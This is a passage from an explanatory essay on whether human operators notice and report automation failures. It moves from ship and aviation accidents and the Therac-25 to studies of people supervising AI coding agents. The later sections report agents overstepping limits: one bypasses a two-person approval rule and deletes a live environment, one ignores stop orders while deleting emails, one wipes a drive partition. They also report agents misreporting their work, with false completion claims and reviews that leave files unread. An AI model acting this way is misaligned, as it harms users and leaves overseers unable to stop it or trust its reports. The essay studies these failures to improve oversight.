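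The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning too, it used the same heading and speed measurements, so the two positions agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted. The true error grew to more than 150 times the alarm's limit, while the difference between the two positions, which the alarm was checking, stayed close to zero.

The officers had several ways to find the error that did not depend on GPS:

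- A second receiver used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the ship grounded. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.
- The depth alarm should have sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. Someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbour. At three metres it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.
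- The radar would have shown Nantucket if the officer on the last watch had switched it from a six-mile to a twelve-mile range.
- Buoys mark the shipping lane into Boston. The chief officer saw a target on the radar where he expected the first buoy, and did not confirm it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west of the lane.

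The lookouts also noticed things that did not fit and promptly reported them: a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lane cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing, because the map showed the ship on course.

The second officer also gave a false report when the master asked about the second buoy, saying he had seen it when he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. After hearing the report, the master visited the bridge and found that it agreed with the hourly plots and the map. All three were based on the same faulty positions, so their agreement was not evidence that the ship was where he thought it was.

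### How far to trust the counts

The experimental samples are small. If the 20 pilots in the 747 study were a random sample of 747 pilots, the 16 who missed the wrong submode would imply a true miss rate between about 58% and 92% (a 95% confidence interval). For the ten out of 12 in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment, the interval is about 55% to 95%. The share of failures in which the pilot had looked at the label, nine out of 16, could be between about a third and three quarters. It is therefore fairly certain that miss rates are high, but uncertain how often pilots missed the submode because they didn't look at the label and how often because they didn't understand it.

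The selection of events matters more. Sarter and Woods built their scenario around difficulties they had already found in a survey of pilots and in watching training sessions. This was a sensible way to study rare problems, but it means that the results are rates per difficult event and not per flight:

misses per flight = difficult events per flight × share of events missed

If a trap of this sort arose once in 1,000 flights and pilots missed it 80% of the time, there would be 0.8 misses per 1,000 flights. The experiments estimate how often pilots miss such traps, but provide almost no information about how often the traps arise. In service, pilots can also encounter fewer traps by avoiding the parts of the automation they do not understand. Woods and Sarter heard from training departments that certain features went unused, and that the most important thing to learn was when to switch the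 automation off. Pilots have less freedom to avoid a trap when an experimenter plants it.

In both the 737 and 747 studies, an instructor or experimenter took the other seat instead of a normal colleague. Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses, so a real second pilot might have caught some of the errors. But several people can miss the same error, as on the *Royal Majesty*, where three watch officers and the master all relied on the same display. In 2017, Jarvis observed in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that very little research had still examined how crews monitor their instruments together.

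The age of the cockpits is a weaker objection. The A320 study tested whether newer automation had removed the problem, and it had not. Mumaw and Billman cite more recent accidents and serious incidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's speed, its attitude or the state of the automation. An industry safety team reviewed 18 such events and found that the crew's attention had always shifted away from the flight path beforehand. Because the team selected events in which crews had lost awareness, its review can show that the problem persists but not how often pilots miss something and land safely. Researchers are still studying how to improve monitoring. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA simulator study that assessed pilots' monitoring before and after special training.

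Trained pilots seem to miss unusual mode problems more often than not in the situations researchers have chosen to test, but those situations seem to be uncommon in ordinary flying.

### What the pilots could not have told anyone

These experiments estimate the chance that a person notices a visible trace, which is one step of the reporting chain. The experimenter's script serves as the independent record.

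On the *Royal Majesty*, that record came from an automatic logger on the bridge, which stored the course and speed that the GPS receiver sent it. From shortly after 13:11 on the first day, it recorded courses alternating between 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336. This let the NTSB date the failure to within seconds, although no officer had noticed it. The investigators read the log because the ship had run aground. If the cable had come loose an hour before Boston, the ship would probably have docked as usual and nobody would have had a reason to read the log.

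Sarter and Woods also compared what they saw in the simulator with pilots' answers to earlier surveys about how well they understood the automation. The pilots in the simulator had more problems, and more severe ones, than the surveys had suggested. This was especially true of pilots with airline experience in automated cockpits. Sarter and Woods suspect that surveys undercount such problems, partly because the situations are rare and partly because pilots are unaware of the gaps in their own knowledge. One pilot told them after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this."

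## When operators notice something odd, can they say what it was?

Some failures are impossible to miss. As Lion Air flight 043 took off from Denpasar, in Bali, on the evening of 28 October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake. The shaking came from the stick shaker, a device that warns pilots that the aircraft is about to stall, or lose lift from its wings. It continued for about 96 minutes, until the aircraft landed in Jakarta. The next morning the same aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people aboard.

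KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs both flights. On flight 043, messages soon indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes. A light labelled FEEL DIFF PRESS, which concerns the system that gives the control column its resistance, also came on. The captain compared the displays, decided his own was wrong and handed over control. Then the aircraft began to dive. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, pointed this out, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

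The captain saw that the stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, was moving without a command from the crew. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a failure pilots train for, and switched off the electric motor that moves it. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, and the nose-down movement resumed almost at once. He switched it off again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

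One faulty part caused all of these symptoms. An engineer in Denpasar had just replaced the sensor on the left side of the nose that measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The plane used its readings to calculate the captain's airspeed and altitude, and the high readings set off the stick shaker. They also went to MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is too high, the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand.

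The crew had never heard of MCAS. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual and the training on differences from earlier 737s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would deal with any fault.

### What the captain wrote down

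After landing, the captain spoke to an engineer, made an entry in the maintenance log, and filed a safety report through the airline's electronic system.

| What happened on flight 043 | Did the cockpit display name it? | Maintenance log | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeeds disagreed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altitudes disagreed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control-feel light came on | Yes | Yes | No |
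| Stick shaker ran for 96 minutes | No | No | No |
| Stabiliser pushed the nose down | No | No | Yes, blamed on another system |
| Captain cut off the stabiliser motor | No | No | No |
| Angle-of-attack sensors disagreed | No | No | No |

In the safety report, the captain wrote that the speed trim system (STS), which also moves the stabiliser automatically, was "running to the wrong direction", and suspected that the difference in airspeeds was the cause. This was a reasonable guess for someone who didn't know about MCAS, and it was close, because Boeing had built MCAS as an extension of the STS. But it would lead anyone repairing the aircraft to fix the airspeed data first and expect that to fix the stabiliser too, when the sensor had caused both problems.

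The captain left out the stick shaker for a similar reason. He believed the problems he had already listed had caused it. A pilot who thinks he knows the cause of a failure may not report what he takes to be its side effects, and engineers then lose the evidence that would have shown he was wrong.

The captain didn't know about MCAS, which limited what he could write about the cause but only partly explains what he left out. He could have written that the column shook all the way to Jakarta, or that the stabiliser moved by itself until he cut off its motor, without knowing why either happened. He had correctly recognised a runaway stabiliser and carried out the checklist for it. Indonesian rules also required him to log every mechanical irregularity. KNKT attributes the incomplete entry to his partial understanding of how the symptoms and the underlying failures were connected.

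Everything he did log was named on a display or panel. The 737 MAX was also supposed to show the message AOA DISAGREE when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT concludes that the crew would most likely have logged the message if they had seen it, and that the matching repair procedure would have led an engineer to check the sensor's readings. A pilot can copy a message without understanding its cause, so a good warning can produce a useful report even from someone with a poor mental model of the system.

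### What happened to the reports

The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log. He flushed part of the system that measures air pressure to address the altitude message, and cleaned an electrical connector to address the light. Both repairs passed their tests, and he released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning. He had skipped a required leak test, but it would not have helped. The standard procedures for the airspeed and altitude messages did not call for a check of the angle-of-attack readings, so following them could not have revealed the fault. The crew had also returned the stabiliser switches to their normal position after landing, which removed another clue.

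The safety report was no more effective. The captain sent the same text to the manager on duty, who was in Saudi Arabia and thought the problem was routine. Lion Air's safety department did not process reports outside office hours and acknowledged this one at about 8:30, some two hours after the crash. By KNKT's reading of the rules, flight 043 was a serious incident that called for an official investigation, but the report did not make it sound like one and ended by saying that the aircraft had landed safely.

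Flight 610 took off at 6:20. The stick shaker started again, and the same messages appeared. Before departure, the cockpit recorder had picked up no discussion of the previous flight's problems, so it is uncertain how much a fuller log entry would have helped these pilots. It would more likely have helped the engineer, who had several hours with the aircraft and was looking for a fault.

Once in the air, the crew also struggled to tell others what was wrong. The first officer told air traffic control that they had a "flight control problem". The controller's procedures did not list this as a suspected emergency, and the crew did not declare an emergency. So the controller added a reminder to the aircraft's label on the radar screen and kept giving the crew new headings, eight in all, each of which took some of their attention.

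Meanwhile the captain was keeping the aircraft level by trimming the nose up each time MCAS pushed it down. Barshi and colleagues count 21 successive activations before he asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention the trimming, and KNKT could not establish why. The first officer, who had been busy with a checklist, trimmed too little, and about a minute later the aircraft hit the sea. The captain may not have realised how much he was correcting, may have been overloaded, or may have assumed that a colleague would notice the need to trim. Barshi and colleagues suggest that, with the column shaking in his hands, he may not have been fully conscious of what he was doing. If so, a person can successfully handle a failure more than 20 times and still be unable to describe it.

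### The other causes of the crash

Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* reports that investigators named nine factors that contributed to the crash, and that the head of the committee said removing any one of them might have prevented it. The crash therefore should not be blamed on a poor log entry alone.

Several of the problems concerned the design. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty part could set it off. Boeing originally let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations could then push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the sensor failure, so the test pilots never faced the stick shaker and the conflicting instruments at the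 same time. The FAA did not oversee this work closely enough. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only when both sensors agree and does not keep reactivating.

Maintenance also failed. A repair company in Florida had most likely calibrated the replacement sensor wrongly. Investigators later showed that the installation test detects a misaligned sensor, so the engineer in Denpasar should have caught the error. He did not record the test values, and the photographs he supplied as proof showed a different aircraft.

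Reporting was weak well before flight 043, in ways that one captain's habits cannot fully explain. The flight recorder shows that an earlier speed and altitude fault occurred on three flights, but crews logged only two of them. Lion Air called a fault repetitive after two occurrences in 30 days, while its maintenance contractor waited for three. None of the log pages the investigators received contained the fault codes that direct engineers to the right procedure. The October maintenance logs were also missing 31 pages, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. Staff had little training in recognising hazards. Only about 5% of the airline's safety reports for December 2018 described hazards, while most described events that had already happened.

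### Reports the manufacturer did not believe

On flight 043, the people who received the reports had too little information. Recipients can also reject a report that deserves attention because their own mental model is wrong. This happened repeatedly with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, which gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The record is partial because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, is based on public documents.

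The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician she had been burned. The technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist later asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out. This was a specific question that AECL could have tested thoroughly. Its engineers replied three days later that the machine could not do this.

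At the second hospital, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept stopping and indicating that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept entering the command to proceed, and the patient felt a burning sensation. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch had caused it, modified the machines and claimed to have made them at least 100,000 times safer. A few months later, a woman treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel stripes of reddened skin. AECL told the hospital that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

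A burn or a tingling sensation has many possible causes, and AECL could not tell from these reports how to reproduce the fault. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, even though the software had nearly full responsibility for safety. When problems began, investigators assumed that the hardware was to blame and did not examine the software, where the fault was. Hospitals that asked about other accidents did not hear of any, so each had reason to think that its own case was a fluke.

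The breakthrough came at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, when an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet at the hospital listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. AECL later clarified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often stopped for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose while trying to get up.

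AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce Malfunction 54. They said an overdose was impossible and suggested the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same kind of correction for another patient, and the same message appeared. Both patients died from their overdoses.

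This time the hospital's physicist took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered what she had typed. After many attempts they discovered that the fault depended on how quickly she made the correction. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished editing within that time, the software could miss the change. The screen then showed the corrected treatment while parts of the machine were still set for the original one. AECL's engineers typed too slowly to trigger the fault, and an operator new to the machine probably would have too.

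The physicist had to practise before he could produce the message at will. When he told AECL, its engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist explained how fast to type. AECL then measured a dose of about 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. According to Leveson and Turner, the malfunction at Yakima also went unacknowledged until people understood the later accidents.

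The operator and the physicist needed to find a sequence of actions that made the fault appear, so that AECL could no longer dismiss it. They did not need to know what was wrong with the code. They also had advantages that most users lack. The same person had seen the same message twice in three weeks, the hospital employed a physicist, and they could experiment on the machine without a patient. Even so, their work exposed only one fault, and a different software error caused the last of the six accidents, in January 1987.

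Users of AI agents would often find it harder to reproduce a failure, because an agent given the same instruction twice may act differently each time. A user who tries and fails has therefore learned little about whether the failure was real. A saved record of the original run is more useful than a second attempt.

The Therac-25 also shows that submitting a report is not enough. The patient in Georgia noticed the failure, attributed it to the right machine and described it within seconds. But whether a report gives the developer enough to act on, and is therefore usable, depends partly on what the developer is prepared to believe.

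### What ordinary surprises look like to pilots

Investigators study accidents because they were disastrous, so accidents are a poor guide to the surprises that pilots deal with and forget. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker studied these everyday surprises using questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots, who had a median of 7,500 flying hours. The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event.

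Most of the surprises were minor. Nine in ten did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. The researchers estimate from the answers that a pilot has about three surprises a year and one worth reporting about every three years.

Of the 176 pilots who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves. An alerting system had warned 7%, and the other pilot had pointed it out to 5%. The survey could include only surprises that someone had noticed, so these figures don't measure the share of all failures that pilots discover, or show that operators can be relied on to catch them. A pilot who noticed three odd events last year and missed none would fill in the questionnaire exactly like one who noticed three and missed thirty. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have had no surprise to describe until shortly before the ship ran aground.

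When the pilots chose from a list of causes, 63% included "system malfunction". They could choose several. De Boer and Dekker do not think that so many systems had really broken. They distinguish three things a pilot might mean by the phrase:

- the automation worked as designed, but the pilot expected something else;
- the automation followed its logic, but the logic did not do what the designer had intended;
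- something was broken.

They argue that the first meaning must be the most common because aviation authorities demand high reliability, and that the 63% is therefore mostly a sign of faulty mental models. They add that pilots also often said they didn't know enough about aircraft systems, and that surprises are more common in more automated aircraft.

This is a plausible inference, but nobody checked the surprises against flight recorders or maintenance records. High reliability doesn't settle the matter either, because the survey covered only the rare occasions when something seemed wrong. The median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, or 336 a year. At three surprises a year, malfunctions would have to cause about 1.9 of them for the 63% to be accurate, or about one every 178 flights. That seems high for serious failures, but less so for small ones. Airliners can fly with minor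 faults awaiting repair, as flight 610 did with a broken radio direction finder.

The captain of flight 043 would have been right to tick "system malfunction". His mental model was also wrong, because he didn't know about MCAS. Both explanations can be true of the same event, and a list of causes cannot separate them.

When a user reports a malfunction, they may have found a real fault or misunderstood a system that is working as intended. The second kind of report is still useful because it shows where the design misleads people, but it needs a different response. The developer can tell which kind it is only by checking a record of what the system did.

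### Inattention or misunderstanding?

De Boer and Dekker designed their analysis to choose between two accounts of why automation surprises people. The first is the complacency account, which Parasuraman and Manzey set out in 2010. On this account, people come to trust automation too much and stop checking it closely. As long as nothing contradicts that trust, they grow more careless, until a failure surprises them.

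Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed the second account, sensemaking, in 2016. They see operators as constantly fitting what is happening into a frame, which is their current understanding of the situation. Operators may overlook or explain away cues that don't fit, until the mismatch grows too large and they have to look for a new frame. On this account, surprises come mainly from complicated situations and gaps in knowledge, and people can be surprised even while paying close attention.

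The accounts lead to different remedies. If the main problem is inattention, reminding people to check should produce more reports and better ones. If the main problem is misunderstanding, people who check carefully may still send reports like the captain's on flight 043. He watched the instruments closely for an hour and a half, but he explained the stick shaker and the stabiliser in terms of airspeed. His case fits the sensemaking account well, though a single case cannot show which problem is more common.

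De Boer and Dekker conclude that the survey favours sensemaking over complacency. They expected complacent pilots to lose much of their trust after a surprise, but 59% of pilots said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a loss in the upper half of the scale. They also expected complacent pilots to need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but most pilots had noticed the surprise themselves. Finally, they expected complacent pilots to name too much trust or poor awareness as the cause, but more pilots named malfunctions and mistaken inputs.

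The evidence on trust is the most useful of the three. It counts against a strong version of the complacency account, in which one bad experience destroys trust, but Parasuraman and Manzey said only that a single experience *may* reduce trust considerably. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours has good reason to keep her opinion after one minor surprise, especially if she caused it by pressing the wrong button. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that the trust pilots report may differ from how closely they monitor the automation.

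The evidence on discovery is much weaker. Complacency is mainly a theory about the failures people miss, and the survey could not include those. If complacent pilots overlook most problems and catch a few, they will describe only the few they caught.

The evidence on causes depends on reading "system malfunction" as misunderstanding, which is the point in doubt. Pilots may also be reluctant to call themselves complacent, or unable to tell that they were. The percentages are hard to compare because they don't all have the same base. The 12% for too much trust is 38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave, while the 63% is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, too much trust is 21%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed the two about equally often. When they rated how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, lack of knowledge scored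 slightly higher, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

These data therefore don't show which of the two accounts is right. A better test would plant a failure and record both where the operator looked and what she understood. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots came close to this. Some of the pilots who missed the wrong mode had not looked at its label, as complacency would predict. Others had looked at the label and still left the mode alone, which fits the other account.

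## Do users of AI agents miss failures as pilots do?

Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary users of AI agents work under different conditions from trained pilots. Some of the differences make an agent's failures harder to notice than an autopilot's, and others make them easier to notice.

### How an agent differs from an autopilot

A manufacturer can document an autopilot's modes and an airline can teach them, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on the wording of the request, the material it has read and the permissions it holds. The user may not know about all of these. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was using elevated access inherited from an engineer to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland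 China went down for about 13 hours. An engineer who relied on the two-person rule would have been wrong about what the agent could do, much as a pilot can be wrong about what a mode does.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the 695 incidents they studied that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is set up as well as on its AI model. Experience with one set-up may therefore mislead a user of another. Pilots face a similar problem when they change aircraft, but they retrain first, whereas an update can change an agent overnight.

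Monitoring is also a recognised part of a pilot's job, whereas the user of an agent has to supervise it on top of her own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this double role asks too much of people. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and it may ask for approval so often that users stop reading what they approve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more work industrial automation takes over, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Mitchell and her co-authors apply this argument to AI agents. They base their position on existing research, not a new experiment, and describe the evidence that this happens with agents as still emerging.

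The biggest difference may be that pilots have instruments that work independently of the autopilot. An airliner's crew can check its measured speed, altitude and heading against what the autopilot should be doing, while the user of an agent often has only the agent's own summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Some of these claims may have done no harm, since an agent can misdescribe good work.

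Agents also leave things out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to go through a set of files. In 67.9% of the runs, they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The fifteen-file job fails in the same way, except that the programmer's agent was editing the files, not just reading them.

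A more capable agent does not necessarily give more warning when it fails. *CURA* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that operate a computer, compares two such agents on the same 361 tasks. The weaker one solved 113 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although 64 of its 331 claims to have finished were false. This is only one pair of models, but it shows how an upgrade could mislead a user who had learned from the weaker agent to expect failures to be reported. That user would be in the same position as the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, whose earlier GPS faults had set off a loud alarm.

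### What users can do that pilots cannot

A crew has to investigate a problem while the aircraft is flying, but the programmer can leave the agent's work unused for a day, open the files, run tests and go back to the old version if she doesn't like what she finds.

She can also question the agent. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, a developer's program could not find some of its database tables. The agent changed the code and said that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the program, saw the same errors and told the agent. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every instruction for creating the tables. Across 286 cases of this kind, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. Yang and colleagues selected cases in which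 the agent had conceded the point, so the study doesn't show how often agents do so. Questioning also helps only a user who already suspects something, and this developer had seen an error message.

Whether a user can stop or undo an agent's work also depends on the set-up. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent begin to delete her email and repeatedly ordered it from her phone to stop, with no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Another user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. It deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

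In both of those incidents the user eventually knew that something had gone wrong. Wang and colleagues classed 152 of their 695 incidents as failures that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people. Their figures come from publicly reported cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are in ordinary use. To measure that, researchers need to plant failures, as in the simulator studies.

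### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each person completed six short tasks for an imaginary gym with the help of a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks. On two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. On the last two, its code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check.

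Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the written requirements at any time. They had to pass the automatic check before moving on, but the researchers told them at the start that it covered only basic functions. The experiment measures how often people find a defect when nothing forces them to look for it. It does not give a fair detection rate for visible failures, because participants had to deal with those before they could continue.

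One of the tasks was to add up what each gym member owed. The program had to count approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored the refunds as well:

correct total = approved charges − refunds

agent's total = approved charges

The two totals differ by the amount refunded, so any test without a refund gives the right answer. A participant could run the supplied example again, or try several cancelled charges, and see nothing wrong. She could expose the defect by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member. The total should be zero, but the agent's code would give $50. She could also find the mistake by reading the code.

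The researchers obtained usable results for 71 silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of them (39%). The researchers also worked out how far each participant had got.

| How the case ended | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Participant checked further, but not for any particular risk | 23 |
| Participant checked for a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
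| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised it. They fixed 26 of those 30 defects, and fixed another two without a targeted test.

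Only six of the 43 misses came from people who did no extra checking. In more than half of the misses, the participant checked in a way that had little chance of finding the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. One participant said of the test cases and the automatic check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some experienced developers at work also treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

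These results don't settle the dispute between the complacency and sensemaking accounts of automation surprise. The six cases without extra checking look like inattention, and the five in which participants had the evidence but did not recognise it look like misunderstanding. The 23 cases of untargeted checking could be either. A participant who reran the example may have been saving effort, or may have believed the example tested everything that mattered. Another participant reported putting in less work than usual because the tasks felt low-stakes.

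The programmers were much better than the Boeing 747 pilots at understanding evidence once they had it, probably because their evidence was plainer. They failed to recognize the problem in five of the 35 cases with revealing evidence (14%), while at least nine of the 13 pilots who looked at the label showing the wrong submode left it alone. A $50 balance that should be zero is already wrong, but the pilots had to think ahead to the descent to see why the label was a problem. The programmers mostly had trouble earlier, in thinking of a test that would expose the defect.

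### Which defects people found

The average of 39% conceals large differences between the six defects.

| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | What exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 |
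| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Show the status of machines | Kept the first-listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Merged classes that were back to back | One class starting as another ends | 1 of 12 |

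If the study had used a different set of six defects, the average could easily have been 20% or 60%. The study is therefore good evidence that people miss many silent defects, but a poor guide to how many they miss in general.

The table also does not support the idea that people find missing actions harder to notice than unwanted ones. The easiest defect to notice was an omission, in which the code failed to subtract refunds, and the hardest was an unwanted action. Six defects are too few to test the idea properly, and these participants had an advantage over pilots because the written requirements mentioned refunds. A pilot waiting for a descent to begin has no such reminder of what should happen.

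### Confidence, skill and experience

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses they gave a 4 or a 5. In the first half of the experiment, their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30) than when they had not (4.12). Their confidence hardly changed after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, although they fixed more defects in the second half.

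Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Since they gave the ratings afterwards, finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough. The ratings can also only be compared within one person, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

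People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8, though part of the difference must be repair time. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, possibly because they were reading or thinking. The researchers recorded gaze with smart glasses, and heart rate and breathing with a watch, but neither device's data reliably predicted who would find a defect.

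People with more programming skill fixed more of their silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect if the main difficulty is thinking of the right test. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who often delegated long tasks to agents were no more thorough or successful than those who seldom did. Mauro and colleagues similarly found that pilots' hours in automated aircraft did not predict their understanding.

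### Did a visible failure make people more careful?

Several participants said that an obvious failure had made them suspicious of the agent. If so, a silent defect should be easier to find soon after an obvious one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

The complacency account would predict this striking difference, because a single success seems to have restored people's trust. But the 11 cases came from only six people. The order of tasks also affected which defects people met at which point, and some defects were much harder than others. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for the difficulty of each task, but they call the result only suggestive. Overall, participants' success rate on silent defects was about 40% both before and after a visible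 failure.

Some differences between the experiment and ordinary work would help participants notice failures, and others would hinder them. Two of every three tasks began with faulty code, and participants saw a failed check in each half of the experiment, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most users. A user whose agent has succeeded 50 times in a row may check less. On the other hand, people may take more care with a program they need than with one for an imaginary gym. The tasks were also short, each asking for a single function. In a large project, a user has more code to read and more possible faults to consider, but she may also know the project well.

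### Errors nobody planted

Researchers who plant defects may choose ones that are unusually hard to find. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using mistakes that AI models had made. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, such as that a list is in order, and stops the program if it is false. Some researchers have proposed that people check short assertions written by an AI model instead of reading all of its code.

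In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions. They recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their answers were right or wrong. They did worst on a function that returns the items two lists have in common. Of those shown its correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, but only 10% of those shown the incorrect one recognised it as wrong. The incorrect assertion failed when an item appeared twice in the first list, which is easy to overlook in a line that otherwise looks sensible.

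A programmer who accepted everything would get all the correct assertions right and all the incorrect ones wrong. To see how well people tell the two apart, it helps to compare how often they accept each:

74% of correct assertions accepted − 51% of incorrect assertions accepted = 23 percentage points

A difference of zero would mean that programmers could not tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, and 100 points would mean that they could do so perfectly. At 23 points, a programmer's acceptance is only weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 10% of an AI model's assertions are incorrect, 7% of those that programmers accept will still be incorrect.

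Plain-language explanations did not help. Accurate ones made no significant difference, and people were less accurate with explanations that left something out than with accurate ones. The incomplete explanations also made people more confident than having no explanation did. An agent's closing summary might have the same effect if it describes 14 edits accurately but omits the fifteenth, although the experiment did not test summaries.

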